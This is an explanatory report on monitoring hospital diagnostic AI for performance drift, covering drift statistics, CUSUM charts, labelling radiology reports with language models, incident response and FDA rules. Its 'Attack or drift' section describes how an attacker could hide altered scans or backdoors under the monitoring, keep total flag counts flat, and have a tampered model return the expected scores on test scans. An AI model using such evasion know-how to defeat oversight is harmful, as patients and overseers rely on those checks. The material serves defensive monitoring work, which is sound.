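Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 heads a day, of which 30 show a bleed. Its AI tool flags 27 of these and 14 of the other 970 scans, 41 in total. The hospital then becomes a trauma centre with 43 bleeds a day, and in the same week a faulty update reduces the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 63%. The tool still flags 27 bleeds and about 14 scans without a bleed. The daily total stays at 41, but the tool now misses 16 bleeds a day instead of 3.

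### What a hospital can track without ground truth

The easiest information to use is in the DICOM fields, which include the patient's age and sex, the scanner's manufacturer and the slice thickness. These fields can reveal a new scanner or a different group of patients, but not changes that affect only the pixels. To detect those, the hospital can run a separate network that turns each image into a list of features.

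The model's scores show changes that affect its answers. If all scores drift slowly towards the operating threshold, a hospital that tracks them can detect the drift before the flags change. When a product returns only a flag, as many do, the hospital can track only the share of scans flagged.

Each of these comparisons asks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same source. For categories, such as the scanner's manufacturer, the chi-square test compares the observed counts O with the expected counts E:

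$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

If 700 of 1,000 scans normally come from one manufacturer's scanners and 300 from another's, and the latest 1,000 scans are split 640 to 360, the chi-squared statistic is 60²/700 + 60²/300, or 17.1. With two categories, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the mix of scanners has almost certainly changed.

For a continuous value such as age, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of patients used to be under 65 and now 45% are, the gap is at least 0.15. With 500 patients in each sample, a gap above about 0.09 is statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 4,000 in each, the threshold falls to about 0.03.

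Learned features come in hundreds, and testing each one separately produces many false alarms. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares them all at once. It transforms each scan's features with a function φ and measures the distance between the averages of the two samples:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi(y_j) \right\|^2$$

To find out how large the distance could be by chance, the software pools the scans, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance. Badea and colleagues did this 999 times for each comparison. If 9 of the random divisions give a distance at least as large as the original distance, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01.

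With enough scans, even a trivial change produces a low p-value, so a low p-value does not show that a change is large. Soin and colleagues also found p-values too noisy to follow over time, so they tracked the size of the test statistic instead. They averaged it over 20 random samples of 2,500 examinations to keep busy and quiet months comparable.

### Simulated drift and the COVID-19 pandemic

Soin and colleagues combined DICOM fields, image features and scores into a single index for a chest X-ray model. They standardised each measure using its normal average and variation, then gave more weight to measures that had followed the model's AUC on earlier X-rays with known labels. They used a Spanish hospital's X-rays from 2013 as the reference and those from 2014 as the incoming stream.

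The researchers imitated a broken filter in the routing software by adding side views to a stream that should have contained only frontal views. The AUC fell from above 0.90 to about 0.85, and the index fell to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUC was about 0.75 and the index about −8. When children's X-rays entered the stream, the index fell more sharply than the AUC. An alarm would still have been appropriate, because makers rarely have clearance to use such models on children.

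These changes were large and artificial. Without them, the model's performance stayed steady throughout 2014, so the experiment could not show whether the index tracks the slower decline that a hospital is more likely to face.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied a real change in 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital network in Mississauga, Canada, taken between 2016 and 2020. From March 2020, COVID-19 brought many X-rays with hazy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon. Patients with other diseases came less often.

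The model's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed. An MMD test on image features and model outputs detected the start and end of the first COVID-19 wave, though with a delay. The alarm showed that the model was working on patients unlike those the hospital had tested it on, not that its measured accuracy had fallen. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC did not measure how well the model handled it.

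An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the averages moved by less than 3%, while results for individual findings moved more. They also warn that the sample a hospital reviews may stop matching its patients. Suppose 8% of a tool's alerts for men and 20% of its alerts for women are false, and the hospital reviews 90 men and 10 women each month to match its earlier mix of patients. It would estimate that 9.2% of alerts are false. If the mix reverses and the hospital doesn't adjust the sample, the estimate stays at 9.2% while the true figure is 18.8%.

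The drift tests were often insensitive. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a change when 5% of the sample was replaced by patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. For men it took 40%, and with only 500 images the test never reached significance. If half the patients were originally men, replacing 40% of the sample with men would raise their share to 70%, which a chi-square test on the DICOM field for sex would detect with about 100 patients. A hospital should therefore run simple tests on labelled fields first and use learned features for changes that the fields do not record.

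### The CUSUM chart

The number of flags varies from day to day even when nothing has changed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* calls this common-cause variation and distinguishes it from special-cause variation, which has a particular cause that the hospital should look for. A control chart plots the count over time and marks the limits within which common-cause variation normally stays.

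Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans a day and flags 41 on average. If the scans are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.041 × 0.959), or 6.27. A chart with a lower limit three standard deviations below the average raises an alarm at 22 flags or fewer. If the average drops to 33, only about one day in 37 has 22 flags or fewer, so the chart takes about five weeks on average to detect the change.

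The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart is faster for small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence from successive days. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the method. For a fall in the number of flags, it can be written as

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{41 - x_t}{6.27} - k\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here xₜ is the number of flags on day t. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero on ordinary days, and the chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds the limit h. The best allowance is half the change the hospital wants to detect. Common choices are k = 0.5, which suits a change of one standard deviation, and h = 5.

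A fall from 41 to 33 flags is 1.28 standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance leaves an average of 0.78 to add each day, so the sum passes 5 on about the seventh day. The following counts are invented but average 33.

| Day | Flags | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 38 | −0.02 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 31 | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.30 | 3.08 |
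| 6 | 29 | 1.41 | 4.50 |
| 7 | 33 | 0.78 | 5.27 |

None of these days comes near the limit of 22 flags on the simpler chart.

An approximation in Bourazas gives the average time to an alarm. If the count has fallen by δ standard deviations and a = k − δ, then

$$\text{days to alarm} \approx \frac{e^{2a(h+1.166)} - 2a(h+1.166) - 1}{2a^2}$$

For the fall to 33 flags, a is −0.78 and the result is 7.1 days. If nothing has changed, a is 0.5 and the result is 938 days, so a false alarm occurs about once every two and a half years. A hospital that also watches for a rise needs a second sum, which halves the time between false alarms to 469 days. With 20 AI products and a two-sided chart for each, staff would get a false alarm about every 23 days.

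If the tool finds 19 bleeds a day instead of 27, it misses about 57 more bleeds than usual in the seven days before the alarm. A smaller hospital with 100 scans a day would need about two months to detect the same relative fall, although the formula is only a rough guide when daily counts are this small.

These intervals assume that daily counts are independent. Bourazas shows that when successive counts have a correlation of 0.5, a chart designed to give one false alarm every 200 days gives one every 38 days. Hospital counts also vary by day of the week and by season, so the chart should plot the difference between each day's observed and expected counts.

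Hospitals were using CUSUM charts before they had diagnostic AI. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) applied them to the rate of babies with a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition. It took the normal rate from births between 2001 and 2004 and monitored births in 2005. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combined control charts with a measure of how unfamiliar each scan is.

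### Ground truth from radiology reports

A CUSUM alarm on the flags does not show why they fell. The tool may be missing eight more bleeds a day, or about nine fewer patients with a bleed may be arriving. The hospital needs to know how many bleeds there were to tell which happened.

Radiologists could confirm or reject every result in the software, but many resist the extra work. However, they write a report on every scan, usually within hours or days. A language model can read the report's conclusion and determine whether it mentions a bleed, and a program can compare that answer with the tool's flag.

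In *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, Carey describes a study of this method by Baylor College of Medicine and the Radiology Partners Research Institute. It covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 US practices, read between December 2023 and May 2024 with a haemorrhage detector from Aidoc. The detector flagged 13,569 scans (4.1%). Radiologists reviewed 200 cases to check the results. According to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, they drew all 200 at random from the flagged scans.

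In these cases, the language model missed one report of a bleed and did not wrongly identify any. The published figures imply that roughly 120 of the 200 scans showed a bleed, so about 60% of the flags were correct. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, which is precise enough for a rough estimate of the positive predictive value.

The sample cannot show how many bleeds the detector missed, because it contains none of the 319,240 unflagged scans. The detector's sensitivity was about 96% if 0.1% of those scans had a bleed, but about 72% if 1% did. Reviewing 200 unflagged scans as well would not have helped much. Even if none had shown a bleed, the true share could still have been as high as 1.5%, which would mean a sensitivity of only 63%.

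Two hundred cases are also too few to show drift. Over six months, that is about 33 cases a month, which gives each month's positive predictive value a margin of error of 17 percentage points. The 37 practices contributed an average of about five cases each, too few to identify a practice where the detector works badly.

The language model could search the reports of all the unflagged scans for missed bleeds, but this would require much stronger evidence of its accuracy. It misread none of about 80 negative reports, but its true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, it would produce more than 11,000 false "missed bleeds" among the unflagged scans, compared with the roughly 8,000 bleeds the detector had found.

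The radiologists' sensitivity on the 200 reviewed scans was also imperfect, at 93.6%, so their reports missed about one bleed in 16 even though the detector had flagged it.

**Results by patient group.** *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024), a conference abstract, used language models to monitor one tool that detects haemorrhage and another that detects clots in the lung. The haemorrhage tool's overall sensitivity was 92.2%, close to the 93.6% in its FDA clearance. Among outpatients, sensitivity was 87.4% for the haemorrhage tool and 77.5% for the lung tool. The intervals are wide (77% to 96% and 59% to 85%), but outpatient results are worth charting separately. An outpatient's scan may wait longer for a radiologist, so a missing flag can matter more.

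**The RADAR prototype.** Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues built a monitor from widely available software, described in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*. One program receives the AI tool's results and another stores them in a database. When the radiologist's report is ready, five small language models read its conclusion, and the answer given by at least three becomes the label. A statistics program then updates the tool's sensitivity and other measures on a web page, where an administrator can open the cases in which the tool and the report disagree.

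The prototype ran for nine months and processed about 16,000 head CTs from 18 hospitals. Agreement between pairs of the five language models ranged from 0.14 to 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The low values mean that some of the models interpreted reports poorly. In a later test on difficult reports, the smallest model had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* reports that later test, which used the same system on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Eight open models and GPT-4o read the reports, and the researchers used labels from four combinations of these models to calculate the performance of Viz.ai's haemorrhage tool. The open models can run on the hospital's own computers, so patient data need not leave the building.

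| Source of the labels | Tool's positive predictive value | Tool's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Three best models | 62% | 53% |
| All nine models, at least five agreeing | 71% | 50% |
| GPT-4o alone | 59% | 51% |
| Eight open models, at least four agreeing | 74% | 46% |

The tool and the scans were the same in every row. If a hospital replaced GPT-4o with the eight open models halfway through the year, the positive predictive value on its chart would rise by 15 percentage points even though the tool had not changed. The hospital should keep the version of the labelling software and its prompt fixed, and relabel old reports whenever either changes.

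Labelling errors may also explain part of the low sensitivity. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the tool flags exactly those 30. The language model correctly labels 95% of the reports that describe a bleed, but also labels 2% of the other reports as bleeds. It then counts about 48 bleeds, of which the tool flagged 28 or 29, so a perfect tool appears to have a sensitivity of 59%. The models mislabelled some scalp bruises as bleeds, which would cause this kind of error.

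The researchers conclude that an ensemble is more reliable than a single model, but their evidence is weak. It is mainly a measure of agreement between the tool's flags and the labels, which was 0.57 for all nine models and 0.52 for GPT-4o. This figure would also rise if the labels repeated the tool's errors. Radiologists reviewed 1,726 reports and found 236 (14%) too vague or incomplete to classify. On the rest, the eight-model consensus was correct in 65% of cases, compared with 78% for GPT-4o and 79% for the best open model. This comparison is unfair to the consensus because the researchers deliberately chose mostly cases where the consensus disagreed with the tool. A random sample of reports labelled by people would settle the question.

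The radiologists had also seen the tool's answer before they wrote their reports. If a false flag persuades a radiologist to report a bleed, or a missing flag leads one to overlook a bleed, the report repeats the tool's error and the program counts the error as a success. To measure this effect, the hospital can ask a second radiologist to read a small random sample of scans without seeing the tool's output.

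### Attack or drift

An attacker who alters the scans of a few chosen patients leaves no visible trace in these counts. Hiding one bleed a month removes one flag from about 1,230, while the monthly total normally varies by 34. Even hiding one bleed every day would only lower the daily average from 41 to 40, and the CUSUM chart would take about 265 days to raise an alarm. Feature comparisons have the same weakness, because one altered scan among thousands hardly moves an average. A backdoor is just as hard to detect while few scans contain its trigger. Only checks on individual files and cases can reveal such attacks.

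A tampered model file can affect every patient, so the change may show up quickly. If someone raises the operating threshold and flags fall from 41 to 20 a day, the sum passes the alarm limit on the second day. A faulty software update would look the same on the chart.

An attacker who controls the model can also keep the chart of total flags flat by suppressing eight correct flags a day and adding eight false ones. The positive predictive value then falls from 66% to 46%. In a week with 287 flags, that drop is far larger than chance would produce, so comparing the flags with the radiology reports would reveal it, provided the radiologists reject the false flags.

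The shape of the curve is weak evidence of the cause. A new scanner or an update can cause a sudden change without any attack, and an attacker can raise the threshold a little each week to imitate drift. A daily test that sends the same stored scans through the inference component is more informative, and it takes a day instead of a week. The scores should stay the same apart from tiny rounding differences. If they change more than that, the cause is in the software or its settings and not in the patients.

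The table shows what a hospital would typically find after the flags have fallen.

| Cause | Bleeds in the reports | Scores on stored scans | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients with bleeds | Fewer | Same | Fewer trauma admissions |
| New scanner that the model reads badly | Same | Same | Fall limited to that scanner |
| Faulty update | Same | Different | Approved update on that day, valid signature |
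| Tampered model file or threshold | Same | Different | No approved change, failed signature check, unexplained login |
| Scans altered on the way to the model | Same | Same, if the stored scans take another route | The model's copies differ from those in the archive |

The stored scans should therefore enter at the same point as ordinary ones and pass through the same conversion step. They should also look like ordinary traffic, because a tampered model that can distinguish them could return the expected scores for them and wrong scores for all other scans. The counts and expected scores should be kept on a separate computer, where an intruder on the inference server cannot edit them.

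Dividing the counts by scanner, site and software version narrows the search further. If the fall affects every scanner at one site while the same product works normally elsewhere, the cause is probably in that site's server or network. Investigators cannot use any of this evidence to identify an attacker without a record of authorised changes. If a technician adjusts the threshold and tells nobody, the stored scans get different scores and no approved change explains the difference, as would happen after tampering.

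## Responding to an alarm and the duties of makers and hospitals

When a chart of daily flags raises an alarm, the hospital knows only that the number has changed. The hospital in the earlier hypothetical example scans 1,000 heads a day, 30 of them with a bleed, and its software normally flags 27 of the bleeds and 14 other scans. Suppose that for the past week the software has flagged only 19 of the bleeds a day, and this morning the count crossed the chart's limit.

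The hospital has little settled practice to follow. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to detect and manage declining performance, in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*. Its questions covered what should trigger a response and what that response should be, according to Akin's *FDA Continues Focus on AI Fronts*. The procedure below is therefore based on who holds which evidence, and no regulator has prescribed it in this form.

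| Step | What the hospital can do | What usually needs the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Save the evidence | Copy scans, archive logs and network logs | Supply logs from inside the software or its cloud server |
| Compare the scans | Check the archive against the scanner | Supply the model's copy, if the software runs in the cloud |
| Check the model | Rerun stored scans, verify the signature | Confirm which files and settings belong to the release |
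| Suspend the tool | Hide the flags or stop sending scans | Withdraw the version from every hospital |
| Find affected patients | Reread scans, check reports, call patients | Warn other hospitals |
| Report | Give the maker the details of each case | Report to the FDA |
| Repair and restore | Test the new version on local scans | Supply a corrected or earlier version |

### Saving the evidence and finding the cause

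Staff should save the evidence before they try to fix anything, because the obvious remedies destroy it. Restarting the server clears its memory, and reinstalling the software overwrites the model file. Scanners also delete older images to free space. The hospital needs the scans as the model received them, the model's answers, the model file, the settings and the access logs. It should keep a hash of each copy on a separate computer so it can later show that the copies are unchanged. A simple checksum is not enough for this, since someone could alter a file without the checksum revealing it. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) warns makers that cyclic redundancy checks, a common type of checksum, catch accidental errors but do not protect against deliberate changes.

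The maker determines whether a product keeps useful logs. The FDA recommends that makers tell users how the product captures evidence of a security event, where it stores the logs and in what format. Since this is only a recommendation, a hospital should ask for this information before buying the product.

In the example, the model's copies of the scans match those in the archive, which match the scanners' originals, so nobody changed the images on the way to the model. Staff then rerun a set of stored scans through the software, and the scores differ from those recorded last month. The server's log shows that the maker installed an update the night before the fall began, and the update's signature is valid.

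A faulty update is now the best explanation. An attack is still possible, because an intruder in the maker's systems could have tampered with the release before the maker signed it, and only the maker can investigate that.

### Suspending the tool or leaving it on

Switching the software off also harms patients, because scans showing a bleed then wait in the queue like any other. Suppose a flagged scan waits 10 minutes for a radiologist and any other scan waits 60. Scans showing a bleed wait an average of 15 minutes with the working software, 28 with the faulty version and 60 with none. If only waiting time mattered, the hospital should leave the faulty version on.

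The danger is that radiologists may read a scan less carefully when it has no flag. Let m₀ be the share of bleeds they miss without the software, m_f the share of flagged bleeds they miss, and m_u the share of unflagged bleeds they miss. If the software flags a share s of all bleeds, the share missed overall is s·m_f + (1 − s)·m_u. This exceeds m₀, and the software does more harm than good, when

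$$s < \frac{m_u - m_0}{m_u - m_f}$$

Suppose the radiologists miss 5% of bleeds without the software. With it, they miss 2% of the bleeds it flags and 10% of those it doesn't. The software must then find at least 62.5% of bleeds, or the radiologists will miss more with it than without it. The faulty version finds 63%, so it is barely better than no software. If the radiologists trusted the absence of a flag so much that they missed 15% of unflagged bleeds, the limit would rise to 77%, and on this measure the hospital should switch the software off.

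Few hospitals know these three rates. Unflagged bleeds also tend to be fainter, so a high miss rate among them does not prove that radiologists relied on the software. The formula is still useful for comparing kinds of product. If no radiologist reads the scans that the software leaves unflagged, m_u is 100% and the limit is 97%, so a hospital should suspend the software after almost any decline.

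If the evidence points to an intruder, the hospital should disconnect the server as soon as it has saved the evidence, however accurate the software still is on average. The formula averages the software's errors over many patients, but an attacker can choose which patients' bleeds go unflagged and may use the server to reach other systems.

The hospital has two options for the faulty update besides leaving the software on or turning it off. If the triage tool's flags are still mostly right, the hospital can keep showing them and warn the radiologists that a missing flag currently means nothing. This keeps most of the time savings, provided the radiologists heed the warning. If the tool has started to produce many false flags, the hospital can run it in the background and hide its answers. This gives up the time savings but still produces the outputs that staff need to test a repair.

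Someone has to be able to make this choice at any hour, so the hospital should name that person in advance and write down the order in which radiologists read scans when the software is off. A department that has cut its night staff because of the software will have the most difficulty working without it.

### Finding the affected patients

During the week, the software left 77 bleeds unflagged instead of the usual 21. Radiologists read all of these scans, so most of the patients got the right diagnosis, though some got it late. The hospital has to quickly find the patients who didn't get the right diagnosis.

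Rereading all 6,769 unflagged scans would take too long, so staff can run them through the previous version, which would flag about 56 of the bleeds that the new version missed. They then check the radiology reports for those scans. If radiologists missed 10% of these bleeds, about six reports will not mention a bleed. A radiologist rereads those scans first, and a doctor calls the patients.

This shortcut requires a sound earlier version. If both versions contain the same backdoor, they will give the same results on the attacked scans. The hospital must also know when the fault began. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would take 6 to 12 months to notice a poisoned pneumonia model. It would then have to recheck between 180,000 and 365,000 scans. These figures are rough and come from a hypothetical scenario, but they show why a hospital should keep old model versions and record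 the date of every change.

The maker cannot do this search because it does not have the patients' later diagnoses. But it knows which other hospitals installed the update, and they may have missed bleeds too. Abtahi and colleagues caution that privacy laws can restrict comparisons of patients across institutions. The maker should therefore warn the other hospitals at once and leave each to search its own records.

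### Reports to the regulator and what they miss

In the US, makers must report deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions, and certain product corrections and removals to the FDA. The hospital should send the maker the dates, the software version and the affected cases, since the maker may not otherwise learn of the fault.

Such reports are a poor measure of how often diagnostic software errs, because someone must first notice a particular failure, and a missed bleed does not look like a failure. The maker states that the software finds 90% of bleeds, so it misses three a day in this hospital even when it works as intended. The 77 missed bleeds show that something is broken only when they are counted together, so a hospital that does not count them has nothing to report.

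The American Hospital Association points out in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks specific to AI. It suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the hospital's patients.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes two situations in which users are less likely to notice a decline in performance. One is a highly automated process with little human involvement. The other is a prediction about a patient's future, because the clinician who later sees the outcome may not be the one who used the software.

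Recalls have a similar gap. The IntelePACS recall concerned a specific flaw that someone could describe and fix, whereas a slow fall in sensitivity has to be measured before anyone can recall the product for it. Manufacturers may also never report some security fixes to the FDA, because its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) sets out circumstances in which the agency does not intend to enforce the duty to report them. A lack of reports may therefore mean that a product is safe, or that nobody has measured its performance.

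### Repairing the model under a change control plan

The quickest repair is to reinstall the previous version, if the maker still offers it and it has no known security flaw. The hospital can then run it in the background for two days, during which about 60 patients with a bleed will arrive. A working version should flag about 54 of those bleeds and a faulty one about 38. A faulty version will rarely match a working one by chance, so the hospital can show the flags again if the results are good after two days. A small hospital with three bleeds a day would need almost three weeks for the same test.

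The maker has to retrain the model if the old version is no longer good enough, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner and the model performs poorly on its images. The FDA generally requires a new submission when a maker changes a product after clearance, which can delay the repair.

A predetermined change control plan can avoid that delay. In such a plan, the maker describes future changes in advance, and the FDA reviews them together with the product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) traces the legal basis to a law of 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI products in August 2025. According to the National Law Review, a plan has three parts:

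- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, including how the maker will retrain the model;
- an assessment of how the changes affect safety and effectiveness.

If the plan covers retraining on images from new scanners, the maker can retrain the model, run the agreed tests and release the new version without another submission. The product must remain safe and effective.

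A plan helps much less with a weakness nobody foresaw. Suppose researchers find an attack on the product, and the maker wants to protect the model with adversarial training. If the plan does not mention adversarial training, the maker has to work out whether the change needs its own submission. Even if the plan mentions it, the retrained model may fail the plan's tests, because adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

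A fast release also leaves less time for hospitals to notice a mistake. The faulty update in the example could have been a planned change that passed all the maker's tests. A hospital should therefore ask for notice of each change and run its stored scans through the new version before it goes live.

### What US rules require and what they recommend

The strictest US rules on the security of these products are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning a product that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker could exploit. The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly and includes products that have only a USB port. Whoever applies to the FDA to market the product, normally the maker, must meet the section's requirements. A maker that later submits a change for review must meet them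 again.

The maker must have processes that give reasonable assurance of the product's security. The table compares the more specific duties with the FDA's recommendations.

| | Section 524B requires | The FDA only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A plan to find, fix and disclose them after sale | Naming the staff responsible, and periodic security tests |
| Updates | Regular updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and updates as soon as possible for critical ones | Telling users how to get authorised versions |
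| Components | A list of all software components, sent to the FDA | Giving users the list in machine-readable form |
| Evidence of an attack | Nothing specific | Telling users what the logs contain and where they are |

The FDA published the current guidance in February 2026. The new edition updates the references to the agency's quality management rules (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026). It does not mandate any particular technical measure (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026), so a maker may use another method, such as its own way of signing releases, if that method satisfies the law.

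The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI products deals more directly with attacks on models. It lists model evasion, which covers adversarial examples. It also lists performance drift as a possible result of an attack, since someone could shift the input data slightly over time.

The suggested protections have gaps. Against evasion, the FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs follow the expected pattern, and it asks makers to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy. An input check will reject a damaged file but may accept an altered scan, which can be a valid DICOM file with ordinary pixel values. A maker could also run the draft's minimum tests, fuzz testing (feeding the software malformed inputs) and penetration testing (trying to break in), without trying an adversarial example.

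The two documents are also hard to reconcile on algorithm changes. The FDA's 2026 guidance includes an example in which an algorithm changes but the software's structure and connections stay the same. It considers such a change unlikely to affect cybersecurity, so the maker can submit shorter security documents. But retraining can make a model easier or harder to mislead, even if nothing else in the software changes. If model evasion is a security risk, as the draft states, a retrained model needs to be tested for it again.

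The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and the FDA's page labelled it "Not for implementation". The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on the B-list, which is for documents it will publish "as resources permit". Reviewers already seem to apply some of the draft's ideas. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI products. It also describes AAMI CR515:2025, a technical report that the FDA has recognised, which lists 15 types of threat, including evasion and tampering with a model's outputs.

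Makers mostly decide for themselves how to monitor a device after sale. They must have a quality system and report serious events, but the FDA generally does not require a performance monitoring plan for devices that go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. More than 96% of AI devices came through this route, according to the American Hospital Association. For novel or high-risk products, the FDA can make a monitoring plan a condition of sale.

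All of these are US rules. Makers that sell in the European Union have to follow its AI Act and its medical device law.

### Whether makers or hospitals should do the monitoring

The American Hospital Association wants makers to be responsible for keeping their products reliable after sale. It argues that hospitals often cannot see inside a product to find a flaw, and that many rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff to monitor one. It asks the FDA for standards that set performance measures, limits that trigger a closer look, and rules on what makers tell users. Fang and colleagues, who developed the Ensembled Monitoring Model, also want policymakers to consider requiring makers to provide monitoring. Such a rule could increase demand for methods like theirs.

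Makers' associations oppose new general requirements. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed considers the existing quality rules robust and warns that "duplicative or prescriptive" additions could harm both safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wants special monitoring only in special circumstances. Makers and hospitals would each like the other to bear most of the cost, so their arguments need to be checked against what each can detect.

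A maker can find a fault that affects all its customers much faster than a single hospital can. Suppose ten small hospitals each scan 100 heads a day. One hospital would need about two months to detect the fall in the example from its own flags, but the maker could detect it in about a week by combining the flags from all ten.

A fault at a single hospital shows up sooner on that hospital's own chart than on the maker's combined chart. If only one of the ten hospitals buys a scanner that the model reads badly, the combined count falls from 41 flags a day to about 40. The maker's chart would take about 11 months to raise an alarm, while the hospital's own chart would still take about two months. The maker could keep a separate chart for each hospital, but it would have no more data than the hospital has and would not know about the new scanner unless someone told it.

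Makers also have a conflict of interest. A maker that discovers a decline in performance has to pay for the repair and may have to report it, so it has a reason not to look too closely. Hospitals bear less of that cost, and they hold the radiology reports that show which flags were right. The makers' argument that existing quality rules are enough would be stronger if those rules required makers to collect this information from hospitals.

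The best division of duties is for makers to watch for faults shared across hospitals and hospitals for local ones, with each giving the other the data it lacks. This does not fully answer the hospital association's point about small hospitals. A hospital without monitoring staff could at least run stored scans through the model every day, which the maker could automate, and tell the maker whenever it changes a scanner. A hospital that cannot do even this will not notice a local fault and should not rely on the absence of a flag.

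US policy on overseeing AI products after deployment is unsettled. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to do this. HospiMedica's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Regulating Generative AI Medical Devices* reports that an FDA discussion paper raises the idea of monitoring generative AI in proportion to risk. A hospital's access to logs, old versions and notice of changes depends largely on its purchase contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.
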